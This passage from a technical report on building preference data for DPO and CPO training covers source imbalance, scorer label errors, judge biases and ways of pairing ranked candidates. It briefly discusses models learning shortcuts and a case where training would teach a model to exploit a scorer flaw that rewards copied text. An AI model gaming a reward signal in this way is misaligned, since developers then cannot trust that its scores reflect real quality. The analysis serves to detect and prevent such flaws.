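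Something similar may have happened with the references. If human translators translate less literally than machines do, a model can learn to be much less literal than the humans. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both the large fall in chrF and the good results of SFT on the same references.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strongly such a habit can predict the label. Suppose that one system writes every chosen output and another writes every rejected one. Take some feature $f$ that has nothing to do with quality, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be how often it appears in the two systems' outputs. If the systems write independently, a rule that looks only at this feature identifies the chosen output with accuracy

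$$\text{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

For example, if one translator writes "due to" in 70% of its outputs and the other in 20%, the rule "prefer *due to*" is right 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two systems doesn't lower this figure, but mixing systems does, as long as each one appears on both sides. However, Curci and colleagues point out that opposite biases in two kinds of prompt can cancel out in the overall figure while the model can still exploit them within each kind.

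Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report an average chrF of 75.95 for the chosen outputs and 78.48 for the rejected ones. Human references score 100 and the other two sources about 60, so references must have made up roughly 40% of the chosen side and a little under half of the rejected side. Although these overall shares are similar, references were probably chosen more often in translation out of English and rejected more often in translation into English, because in Xu and colleagues' scoring they had the highest average out of English and the lowest into English. CPO lowered chrF only out of English.

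When a system's typical phrasing predicts that its output will be the rejected one, the model can also learn less from the output's actual errors. Once the model has made that phrasing unlikely, the pair has little weight in the loss and teaches the model little more about the dropped phrase or wrong word that made the rejected output worse.

### MT-Pref and the 46% share

In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid such habits by using more systems. Their dataset, MT-Pref, has about 18,000 pairs in 18 translation directions. Up to six systems translated each sentence: GPT-4, Google Translate, ALMA-13B, two sizes of the translation model TowerInstruct, and NLLB-54B, Meta's model for about 200 languages. Agrawal and colleagues then paired the best translation of each sentence with the worst.

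The chosen outputs were spread fairly evenly over GPT-4, Google Translate and the TowerInstruct models, but NLLB supplied about 46% of the rejected ones. Suppose NLLB also supplied 6% of the chosen outputs (an invented figure). A rule that always rejected NLLB's output, without assessing the translation, would be right on 46% of pairs and wrong on 6%. Guessing on the other 48% would bring its accuracy to 70%. NLLB's outputs were often worse, so avoiding them is partly justified, but the loss doesn't distinguish NLLB's errors from its harmless traits.

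Even so, training TowerInstruct-7B on MT-Pref with CPO helped. For translation out of English, COMET rose from 84.32 to 85.05 and chrF from 52.25 to 52.95. Agrawal and colleagues argue that using a variety of systems kept the model from adopting any one system's style. They did not train on a version with fewer NLLB outputs, so we don't know whether the imbalance limited the improvement.

They also trained the same model on Xu and colleagues' three-source pairs. COMET rose to 84.89, but chrF fell to 49.87 and the translations became significantly longer. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 is responsible. It supplied 45% of the chosen outputs in that dataset, and the chosen outputs are longer on average than the rejected ones. An ablation by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggests that the human references lowered chrF instead, since removing them eliminated the loss, while removing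 GPT-4's outputs made it worse. But they trained a different model and did not report output lengths, so GPT-4 could still be responsible for the longer translations.

### Sampling only from the model being trained

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead dropped the outside sources. They drew 50 translations of each sentence from ALMA-13B and ranked them with XCOMET. They also found the rank of the model's ordinary translation, the one it produces by always taking the most probable next token. They used an output a fixed number of places above that rank as the chosen side and one a fixed number of places below it as the rejected side.

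They set these distances so that the average scores on the two sides, 97.3 and 87.8, nearly matched the 97.2 and 87.9 of the three-source data. The comparison is unusually clean because it changes the origin of the outputs while keeping their measured quality almost constant.

| Candidates used for CPO, out of English | XCOMET | KIWI-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (ALMA-13B) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
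| Three sources | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| 50 samples from ALMA-13B | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |

For translation out of English, the model's own samples produced 93% of the XCOMET gain and 72% of the KIWI-XXL gain achieved with all three sources, with about a quarter of the chrF loss. For translation into English, they produced 72% of the XCOMET gain. After tuning the quality of the chosen and rejected translations, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reached an XCOMET score of 92.87 out of English, slightly above the three-source score. Outside systems therefore added only a little for a model that could already translate well.

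Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRPO*, also sampled from the model being trained, but used its probabilities to decide which samples to pair. CRPO stands for Confidence-Reward driven Preference Optimization. The method draws 64 translations per sentence and makes the highest-scoring one the chosen output, $y_w$. For each possible rejected output $y_l$ it then computes

$$\text{CR}^+=K\,\big[R(y_w)-R(y_l)\big]+\big[\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big],$$

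where $R$ is the score on a scale from 0 to 1, $\pi$ is the model before training, and $K=50$ puts the two terms on a similar scale. The candidate with the largest value becomes the rejected output. The method skips candidates that the model finds less likely than the chosen output.

In the Bonn pair, the scores differ by 11 points and the rejected output's log-probability is 2 higher than the chosen one's, so $\text{CR}^+$ is $50\times0.11+2=7.5$. A scrambled sentence would have a much larger score gap, but CRPO would discard it because the model would be very unlikely to produce it. CRPO thus looks for flawed translations to which the model currently gives a higher probability than it gives to a better one.

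Cui and colleagues compared this with Xu and colleagues' three-source pairs, using DPO with an added SFT term in every case. The scores below are averages over ten translation directions. CRPO used XCOMET-XL, but not COMET-22, to select its pairs.

| Training data | ALMA-7B: COMET-22 | ALMA-7B: XCOMET-XL | NLLB-1.3B: COMET-22 | NLLB-1.3B: XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.59 | 92.03 | 83.62 | 89.47 |
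| Three sources | 85.81 | 92.74 | 84.65 | 90.25 |
| Own samples, best against worst | 85.94 | 92.51 | not tested | not tested |
| Own samples, CRPO | 86.18 | 93.11 | 84.69 | 90.74 |

CRPO did best for both models. Cui and colleagues attribute the weaker result of the three-source data mainly to distribution shift, meaning that outputs from other sources differ from what the model would write. Their results give this explanation limited support. With plain best-against-worst pairing, ALMA's own samples beat the three-source data on COMET-22 but lost to it on XCOMET-XL, so much of CRPO's advantage seems to come from how it selects pairs.

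The results for NLLB-1.3B fit the distribution-shift explanation even less well. None of the three sources is an NLLB model, so the shift should be greatest for this model. Yet training on the three-source data produced 96% of CRPO's gain on COMET-22. NLLB-1.3B is a weaker translator than ALMA-7B, so it may have had more to learn from better translations.

### Evidence from chat models

For chat models, the risk of mixing sources depends on the task. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on pairs from different sources. The source made almost no difference on general benchmarks. They repeated the experiment with safety prompts and measured how often each model gave a fully harmful answer to 100 harmful requests.

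| Source of the safety pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o chosen, own sample rejected | 56% | 66% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 30% | 39% |
| Best and worst of own samples | 16% | 29% |

When GPT-4o supplied every chosen answer, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly. Both are signs that the model had found a shortcut, but the shortcut was hard to identify. For Llama-2-7B trained to prefer human-chosen answers over its own, matching the average lengths of the two sides lowered the harmful rate only from 51% to 49%, and removing stray formatting raised it to 60%.

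Two groups disagree about whether a fixed pair of models can produce good general-purpose data. Geng and colleagues took every chosen answer from a model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected answer from a model in the same family half that size. Training on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with data generated by many strong models and judged by GPT-4o.

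Curci and colleagues tried the same approach with other model pairs and trained mostly smaller models. For OLMo2-1B, judge-ranked data from many models raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while data from fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. The judge could explain part of that difference, but using more generators without a judge also recovered some of the lost performance for most models. Fixed pairs can work, but the results seem to depend on the models.

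The Olmo 3 developers used both fixed-pair data and judge-ranked data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the two improved different skills and that combining them worked better than using either alone. In both kinds of data, the chosen answers tended to be longer than the rejected ones. The difference was more than about 540 tokens in a fifth of the pairs, so the developers added a length control.

### Mixing sources and checking the balance

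If the model already performs the task reasonably well, its own samples are the safest starting point. They need no outside system, and the chosen and rejected outputs share a style. Outside systems are worth adding when their outputs are clearly better than the model's, as GPT-4's were for translation into English. Outputs from every system should then be eligible for either side of the pair. Human references are the riskiest source to use in a contrastive loss, but developers can still use them for SFT or, as Li and colleagues did, for scoring.

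Weighted Preference Optimization is another option when a dataset of outside outputs already exists. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* explains that this method gives more weight to pairs the current model is likely to produce, which brings training closer to on-policy data without generating new outputs.

Whatever the mixture, it takes only a few minutes to count how often each source appears on each side. The figures here are invented, for 1,000 English-to-German pairs:

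| Source | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model being trained | 330 | 420 |
| System A | 450 | 180 |
| Human reference | 220 | 400 |

A rule that favours System A whenever it appears would be right on 450 pairs, wrong on 180 and guessing on 370, for an accuracy of 63.5%. Sources should be counted separately for each language direction or type of prompt, since opposite imbalances can cancel in the total. Length should be checked the same way, but in addition to source, not instead of it. *Style over Substance* (2026) audited preference data for descriptions of emotions. A classifier given only the system that wrote each text scored 65.5 at predicting the preferred one, against 56.1 for a classifier given only the lengths.

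No experiment has established how much imbalance between sources is safe. A better system ought to win more often, so discarding pairs until every source wins and loses equally would remove some of the real difference in quality along with the difference in style. If one source dominates the chosen or rejected side, a more informative test is to train one model with that source and one without it, then compare them on a metric that wasn't used to choose the pairs.

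## Scoring the candidates and how often the labels are wrong

Xu and colleagues used two translation metrics to label the pairs for about 20,000 prompts, too many for people to check one by one. Some labels in such a dataset will be wrong, and a rough calculation shows how many to expect and where.

### Three kinds of scorer

A reference-free translation metric, such as KIWI-XXL, takes a source sentence and one candidate translation and predicts the rating a person would give that translation. Its developers train it on translations that people have rated. The predicted rating has many decimal places, so two different translations almost never tie.

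A reward model does the same for chat answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes a typical one as a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. Bradley-Terry training uses only score differences within a prompt, so the scores can rank the candidates for one prompt, but an answer that scores 3.1 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2.4 on another.

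An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade candidates, and it needs no special training. The developer gives it the prompt, a candidate and a rubric, or list of grading criteria. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested a rubric with five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning), each marked from 1 to 5. Adding the marks would give a score between 5 and 25, but Soumik had the judges compare two answers and recorded their verdicts. Compared with a minimal prompt, the rubric changed five judges' agreement with human preferences only slightly, by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points.

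Comparing candidates two at a time takes more work than scoring them separately. Scoring eight candidates separately takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair is compared in both orders. The number of comparisons a candidate wins can serve as its score.

Scoring two answers separately and choosing between them don't always give the same result. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI judges 29 questions with two strong answers each and repeated every judgment 50 times. When the judges scored the answers separately, the two answers' scores differed on average by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When the judges had to choose, they still picked winners, but 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for the same question.

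### How often a noisy scorer mislabels a pair

Suppose each candidate has a true quality $q$ and the scorer adds a random error $e$, so the score is $s=q+e$. Let $q$ and $e$ be independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Real scorers are more complicated, but this model shows how wrong labels arise.

The true qualities of two randomly chosen candidates differ by $D=q_1-q_2$, and the scorer's errors on them differ by $E=e_1-e_2$. The scorer ranks the worse candidate higher when $E$ has the opposite sign to $D$ and is larger in size. The signs are opposite half the time. Because $D$ and $E$ have the same spread, $E$ is larger in half of those cases, so the scorer mislabels 25% of random pairs.

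For best-against-worst pairing, it helps to start from the score gap $d=D+E$. Given the gap, the true difference $D$ is normal with a mean of $d/2$ and a variance of 1. The probability that the supposedly better output is really worse is therefore

$$P(\text{label error}\mid d)=\Phi(-d/2),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. This also holds for the best and worst of three, because the middle candidate's score gives no further information about the other two. The gap between the best and worst of three scores has the density

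$$g(d)=\frac{3}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/8}\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{12}}\right)-1\right].$$

Averaging the error probability over this density gives

$$\int_0^\infty \Phi(-d/2)\,g(d)\,\mathrm{d}d=\frac12-\frac3\pi\arcsin\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\approx 15.5\%.$$

The errors are concentrated in the pairs with small gaps:

| Score gap, best against worst of three | Share of pairs | Labels that are wrong | Share of all label errors |
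|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 13% | 37% | 31% |
| 1 to 2 | 29% | 23% | 43% |
| 2 to 3 | 29% | 11% | 20% |
| Above 3 | 29% | 3% | 6% |

This is a problem for anyone who wants good rejected outputs, because an output nearly as good as the chosen one will usually have a similar score, and the scorer is least reliable when scores are close. In the Bonn example, suppose that quality and scorer error both have a standard deviation of 5 points. The pair with scores of 92 and 81 then has a 14% chance of being in the wrong order. Pairing the 92 with the 88 would give a better rejected output but raise that chance to 34%. Developers can discard close pairs, but they would also lose many of the good rejected outputs.

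Real judges are also less reliable on close pairs. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had language models compare school texts that teachers had already compared for ease of understanding, presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 96% of the pairs in the quarter with the widest gaps between human ratings, but on only 66% in the quarter with the narrowest. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar contrast in five judges from 2026. In one test set, GPT-4-Turbo had written a clear answer and a deliberately less clear answer to each question, and the judges picked the clear one 94% to 98% of the time. On pairs from five public DPO datasets, they picked the response labeled as chosen only 72% to 80% of the time, though some of those labels may be wrong.

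Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm when the goal is to rank texts or systems, because they average out over many comparisons. They average out less in a preference dataset with one pair per prompt. A wrong label on a near tie swaps two outputs of almost equal quality, but DPO's first update gives that pair the same weight as any other.

The 25% error rate for random pairs is plausible. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with human labels on one test set, and 11 of them matched the labels on 65% to 77% of pairs. People also disagree with one another, so some of these mismatches aren't judge errors.

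### Averaging, swapping and ties

Scoring each candidate more than once and averaging the scores reduces random errors. If two scorers are equally good and their errors are independent, averaging their scores lowers the share of wrong labels from 15.5% to 9.8% when each pair is made from the best and worst of three candidates. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the share falls only to 14.6%. Scores on different scales need to be rescaled before averaging, or the scorer with the wider spread will dominate the average.

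Xu and colleagues averaged two metrics from the COMET family, so the metrics' errors are probably correlated. Averaging them made little difference to the trained model. For translation out of English, its KIWI-XXL score was 85.74 with pairs chosen using the average, 85.87 using KIWI-XXL alone and 85.43 using XCOMET alone.

A judge that compares two candidates side by side may favour whichever comes first, so developers often run each comparison twice with the order swapped. If the judge returns probabilities, averaging the two runs removes the position effect. Lukassen and colleagues did this with eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The second run doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. The extra run is affordable because the median language-model judge from 2026 costs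 37 times as much as these models.

If the judge returns only a verdict, a common rule is to keep it when both runs agree and record a tie otherwise. Soumik found that this rule raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on ordinary chat answers. On a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, the rule lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because it turned correct verdicts into ties, which the benchmark counts as wrong.

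Developers building a preference dataset usually drop tied pairs. If one output in a tied pair was actually better, dropping the pair loses some data but doesn't create a wrong label. Labelling ties at random would mislabel about half of such pairs. Rubric scores are coarse, so several candidates may share the top score. Any of them can be the chosen output as long as the rejected one scored lower.

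Suppose that, in the simple model, two runs judge the same random pairs with independent errors. Both runs are right on 7 pairs in 12, both are wrong on 1, and they disagree on the other 4. The agreement rule therefore keeps two-thirds of the pairs and halves the error rate, from 25% to 12.5%. The error rate doesn't fall further because both runs are more likely to err on close pairs.

### Why scorers overrate the chosen output

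A candidate can get the top score because it is good or because the scorer overrated it. In the simple model, these two causes contribute equally on average. The scorer overrates the top candidate by an average of 0.6 standard deviations when there are three candidates, 1.0 when there are eight and 1.6 when there are 50. It underrates the bottom candidate by the same amount, so the true difference in quality is on average half the score gap.

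Drawing more candidates makes the order of the pair more reliable, because the best and worst scores are further apart. The label error rate falls to about 4% with eight candidates. The chosen output is also better on average, though by less than its score suggests.

Assuming a normal distribution is optimistic here, because real scorers can have blind spots. In the search-query experiment by Krastev and others, for example, the relevance scorer rewarded copied text. Suppose 1% of candidates exploit a flaw like this and always score highest. With three candidates per prompt, they would make up about 3% of the chosen outputs. With 50, they would make up nearly 40%, and training would teach the model to exploit the flaw.

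### Length, position and style

Averaging and agreement rules reduce random errors. They do much less about a bias, which pushes the verdict in the same direction every time.

Lukassen and colleagues measured biases by showing judges a pair of answers, then showing them the same pair with one change that should not affect the verdict. The table gives the number of verdicts per 100 that changed, minus the number that change when the judge sees the same prompt again. The 2026 judges are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

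| Change to the pair | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o (2024) | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer with redundant text | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer with redundant text | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Rewrite one answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |

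Position bias has almost disappeared from the newest judges. The 2026 judges penalise padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias, because penalising that answer leaves the verdict correct. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, since padding or an angry tone can make an answer less clear and an invented citation is a real fault. But the labels will partly reflect tone, even when a developer wants them to reflect accuracy.

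The direction of length bias also varies between judges from the same period. Soumik tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers where one was a longer version of the other with no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

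Formatting had a larger effect. On pairs with the same content, four of the five judges preferred the version with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose. Two people who judged a sample of 30 of these pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

### Judges that favour related models

When candidates come from several systems, a judge may favour the system it is related to. This is hard to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers higher might simply write better ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank an answer receives from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer receives from outside judges. A high rank from the answer's own model doesn't count as favouritism if the outside judges rank it highly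 too.

The bias can also extend to a model that has only trained on another model's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

The leakage score measures how much a judge inflates the win rate of its own student, relative to the average of two judges. For example, if a student wins 62% of comparisons according to its related judge and 38% according to the other, the related judge's figure is 12 points above the 50% average, an inflation of 24%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias doesn't appear in every pair.

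For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These students learned by supervised fine-tuning on text the related model wrote. Li and colleagues also ran a version closer to this report's subject, in which the large models only labelled pairs of existing answers and the students trained on those labels with DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2%. A judge's preferences can therefore reach the student through the labels alone, but the effect was much smaller than with supervised fine-tuning.

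The judges' favouritism seems to come from writing habits they share with their students. It doesn't seem to depend on recognition, because the judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the formatting had almost the same effect.

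A developer can avoid much of this by choosing a scorer from a different family than the systems that supply candidates. If that isn't possible, the developer can re-score a sample with a second, unrelated scorer. A source that wins much more often under the related scorer is probably benefiting from that scorer's bias. Evaluating the trained model also requires a different judge.

### Keeping only the pairs on which two passes agree

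*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) applied the agreement rule in a small experiment from November 2026, which aimed to make a Chinese model with 0.6 billion parameters write less formulaic essays. The model wrote eight candidates for each of 32 prompts, and Qian formed 382 pairs of essays whose lengths differed by no more than 100 characters. GLM-5.3-Flash judged every pair twice, in separate sessions and with the order swapped. The two passes agreed on 307 pairs, or 80%, and Qian discarded the rest.

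After DPO training on the first 89 of these pairs, the judge compared the trained and original models' essays on 24 new prompts. It preferred the trained model's essay 18 times and the original model's twice, and rated four as ties. The trained model also stopped repeating phrases. Qian then trained on 240 pairs, and the median essay shrank to 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300.

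The judge preferred short answers. In 68% of the pairs that survived the filter, the chosen essay was the shorter one. A judge with this preference tends to pick the shorter essay in both orders, so the two passes agree and the filter keeps the pair. Before the filter, the judge had passed a qualifying test by getting 16 out of 16 pairs with known answers right, but those pairs were easy, so the test didn't show how it chooses when quality is nearly equal.

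Balancing the lengths across the whole dataset did not help. Qian also tried using only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters, but the essays still became too short, possibly because a more colloquial style tends to be briefer. Adding a small SFT term on the chosen outputs restored part of the length. A weight of 0.1 kept the improvement in style, but a weight of 0.3 removed it. Qian tested only one small model with one judge and one type of essay, but a similar bias could pass through any filter that runs the same judge twice.

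### Checks to run before training

The most useful check is to have people label a small sample of the pairs without seeing the scores, then compute the scorer's agreement with them separately for narrow and wide score gaps. A single overall figure can hide a serious fault. Low agreement on close pairs is normal, but frequent disagreement on wide-gap pairs means the scorer is measuring something other than what people value. In Brocai and Becker's 12 tests of judges, consistency on wide-gap pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking, while consistency on close pairs correlated at only 0.25.

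Close pairs need a larger sample. Qian calculates that it takes about 60 pairs to distinguish a true rate of 70% from chance, 100 for 65% and 300 for 60%, with an 80% probability of detecting the difference. In the simple model, the labels in the narrowest band are right 63% of the time, so a sample of 50 such pairs would often fail to show that the scorer is better than chance.

At least two people should label each pair, with the two responses shown in different orders, because human labels also contain errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had different people judge the same pair in each order and warns against treating human annotation as an absolute gold standard. If two people agree on only 70% of the close pairs, a scorer that agrees with each of them on 68% does about as well as another person would.

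The other check needs no human labels. For each pair, the developer subtracts the rejected output's length from the chosen output's, then looks at the median difference and how often the chosen output is shorter, again separately for narrow and wide score gaps. An imbalance confined to the close pairs suggests that the scorer is using length to break near ties. In Qian's data, the chosen output was shorter in 68% of 307 pairs. If length had played no part, that share would rarely have fallen outside 44% to 56%. A difference in length isn't always a fault, since a translation that leaves out the strike is both shorter and worse. If people in the human sample choose the shorter output about as often as the scorer does, the imbalance probably reflects quality. Otherwise, the developer should correct it before training.

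## Which ranks to keep and what is lost by dropping the middle

Scoring produces a ranked list of candidates for each prompt, but a loss such as DPO or CPO needs pairs. Xu and colleagues kept only the best and worst of three candidates, discarding about 20,000 translations they had already scored. This practice is still in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes pairing the best of four samples per prompt with the worst, keeping up to two rejected outputs when several tie for the lowest score.

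### Ways to pair a ranked list

The table lists the main schemes for eight candidates, where rank 1 is the best. The last column uses the earlier simple model of scorer error, in which true quality and scorer error have the same spread.

| Scheme | Pairs formed | Number of pairs | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1–8 | 1 | 4% |
| Best against a random other | 1 and any one of 2 to 8 | 1 | 17% |
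| Best against every other | 1–2, 1–3, … 1–8 | 7 | 17% |
| Best-middle-worst | 1–4, 4–8 | 2 | 18% |
| All pairs | every combination | 28 | 25% |
| Neighbours with a stride of 2 | 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 | 3 | 31% |
| Neighbours | 1–2, 2–3, … 7–8 | 7 | 39% |

Pairing the best candidate with the worst produces by far the fewest label errors, because it always uses the widest score gap. Pairing candidates with neighbouring ranks produces the most, and the error rate rises as candidates are added because the scores get closer together. With 32 candidates, about 46% of neighbouring pairs would be in the wrong order, close to the 50% expected from random labelling.

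The other schemes introduce those errors, but they also include comparisons that best-against-worst pairing leaves out. In the Bonn example, best-middle-worst pairing would reject the middle translation, which scored 88, against the 92 and choose it against the 81. The 92–88 pair contrasts two correct translations, so it teaches at most a preference in wording. The 88–81 pair shows the model a second way to mention the strike.

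### Four schemes compared on Chinese-English translation

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared four of these schemes before Xu and colleagues published their work. They sampled 8, 16 or 32 translations of each Chinese sentence from BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters. They scored the translations with BLEURT, a neural metric that compares a translation with a reference, but used the model's own samples as references instead of human translations. Each translation's score was its average BLEURT against all the samples for that sentence, so the translation most similar to the others ranked first.

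They then trained BLOOMZ with DPO on each set of pairs and measured BLEURT against human references on the WMT 2021 test set. Before DPO, the model scored 59.6.

| Scheme | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Best-middle-worst | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Neighbours with a stride | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| Neighbours | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |

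The stride grew with the number of candidates, from 2 to 4 to 8. Adding the middle output changed the score by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3, so it had no clear effect. Using neighbours lost part of the gain at every size and most of it with 32 candidates, but even the worst of these models beat the untrained one.

Yang and colleagues report only BLEURT for this comparison, and they also used BLEURT to produce the ranking. Their results for a related model, BLOOMZ-mt, show that BLEURT can be misleading. Loosening DPO's KL constraint by setting $\beta$ to 0.1 raised BLEURT from 60.3 to 64.5 but lowered COMET from 77.0 to 71.3, and they saw repetitive output at low values of $\beta$. Their comparison of the schemes would be more convincing if it included COMET.

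### Why the middle output cancels at first

The DPO gradient explains why adding the middle made so little difference. At the start of training every pair has a weight of one half. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the output ranked $k$. Leaving out the constant $\beta$, the two pairs of best-middle-worst pairing push the model by

$$\tfrac12(g_1-g_4)+\tfrac12(g_4-g_8)=\tfrac12(g_1-g_8).$$

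The middle output is rejected once and chosen once, so its two effects cancel, leaving the push from a single best-against-worst pair. The same happens when outputs are paired with their neighbours in the ranking, because every output except the first and last appears once on each side. If the pairs for a prompt are in the same batch, all three schemes initially move the model in the same direction.

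The three pairing schemes start to differ as the weights change. Suppose training has given the best output a margin of 2 over the worst, with the other outputs evenly spaced between them. A best-against-worst pair now has a weight of $\sigma(-2)=0.12$, so it has little further effect on training. In best-middle-worst pairing, each pair has a margin of only 1 and a weight of 0.27. Pairing neighbours among 32 candidates gives 31 pairs, each with a margin of 0.06 and a weight of 0.48, so training still pushes the best and worst outputs apart almost as strongly as it did at the start. Those weights would fall to 0.27 only when the total margin reached 31.

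Pairing neighbours could therefore have harmed the model in two ways. Its later updates may have taught it false distinctions between translations of nearly equal quality. It may also have moved too far from its starting point, since 31 pairs per sentence mean many more updates in one pass through the data. Yang and colleagues blame the similarity of adjacent translations, but they did not hold the number of updates constant, so their experiment can't separate the two causes.

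### When the other candidates do change the result

The pushes on middle-ranked outputs do not cancel in every scheme. The next table lists the number of times each output is chosen minus the number of times it is rejected, which gives the relative push on that output in the first DPO update.

| Scheme | Rank 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
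| Best-middle-worst | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Neighbours | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Best against every other | +7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| All pairs | +7 | +5 | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |

Using all pairs pushes good outputs up and bad ones down in proportion to their rank. Pairing the best output with each of the others pushes up only the best and pushes down the rest, including a second-best output that may be nearly as good.

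Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, tested both schemes on chat models and found a large benefit. For each prompt, they used a reward model to score four responses from the UltraFeedback dataset and five from a fine-tuned Llama-3 model. They kept eight of these, consisting of the two best, the two worst and four chosen at random from the rest. They then trained two models with DPO on each set of pairs and measured how often each trained model beat the model it started from. They averaged these win rates over two automatic judges and two public benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares the answers.

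| Scheme | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, average | Qwen2-0.5B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 74.75% | 67.38% | 57.09% |
| Best against every other | 86.69% | 79.23% | 58.10% |
| All pairs | 82.79% | 78.25% | 58.68% |

Using the other six responses raised the average win rate by 11 to 12 points for Mistral-7B, but by less than 2 points for the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B. On the larger model, using all possible pairs did no better than pairing the best response with each of the others, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that variety among the rejected outputs matters more than variety among the chosen ones. *MPPO* (2024) also found that pairing the best response with all the others was the strongest of its pairwise variants.

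This is the best evidence against discarding the middle, but the comparison on Mistral-7B varied more than the pairing scheme. Zhao and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$ for best-against-worst pairing and 0.05 for the other schemes, choosing the value that worked best for each. That is a fair way to compare methods, but it means the models also differed in how tightly training held them to their starting point.

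The mixture of sources may also explain why this result differs so much from the translation result. Zhao and colleagues argue that the worst response is often a trivial negative, so poor that the model learns little from rejecting it. If the worst response also usually came from UltraFeedback and the best from the Llama-3 model, the model could have learned to tell the sources apart from best-against-worst pairs. Comparing the best response with every other one would include pairs from the same source and weaken that shortcut. This is only a possibility, because Zhao and colleagues do not report how often each source supplied each rank. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, every candidate came from the model being trained, so this shortcut did not exist.

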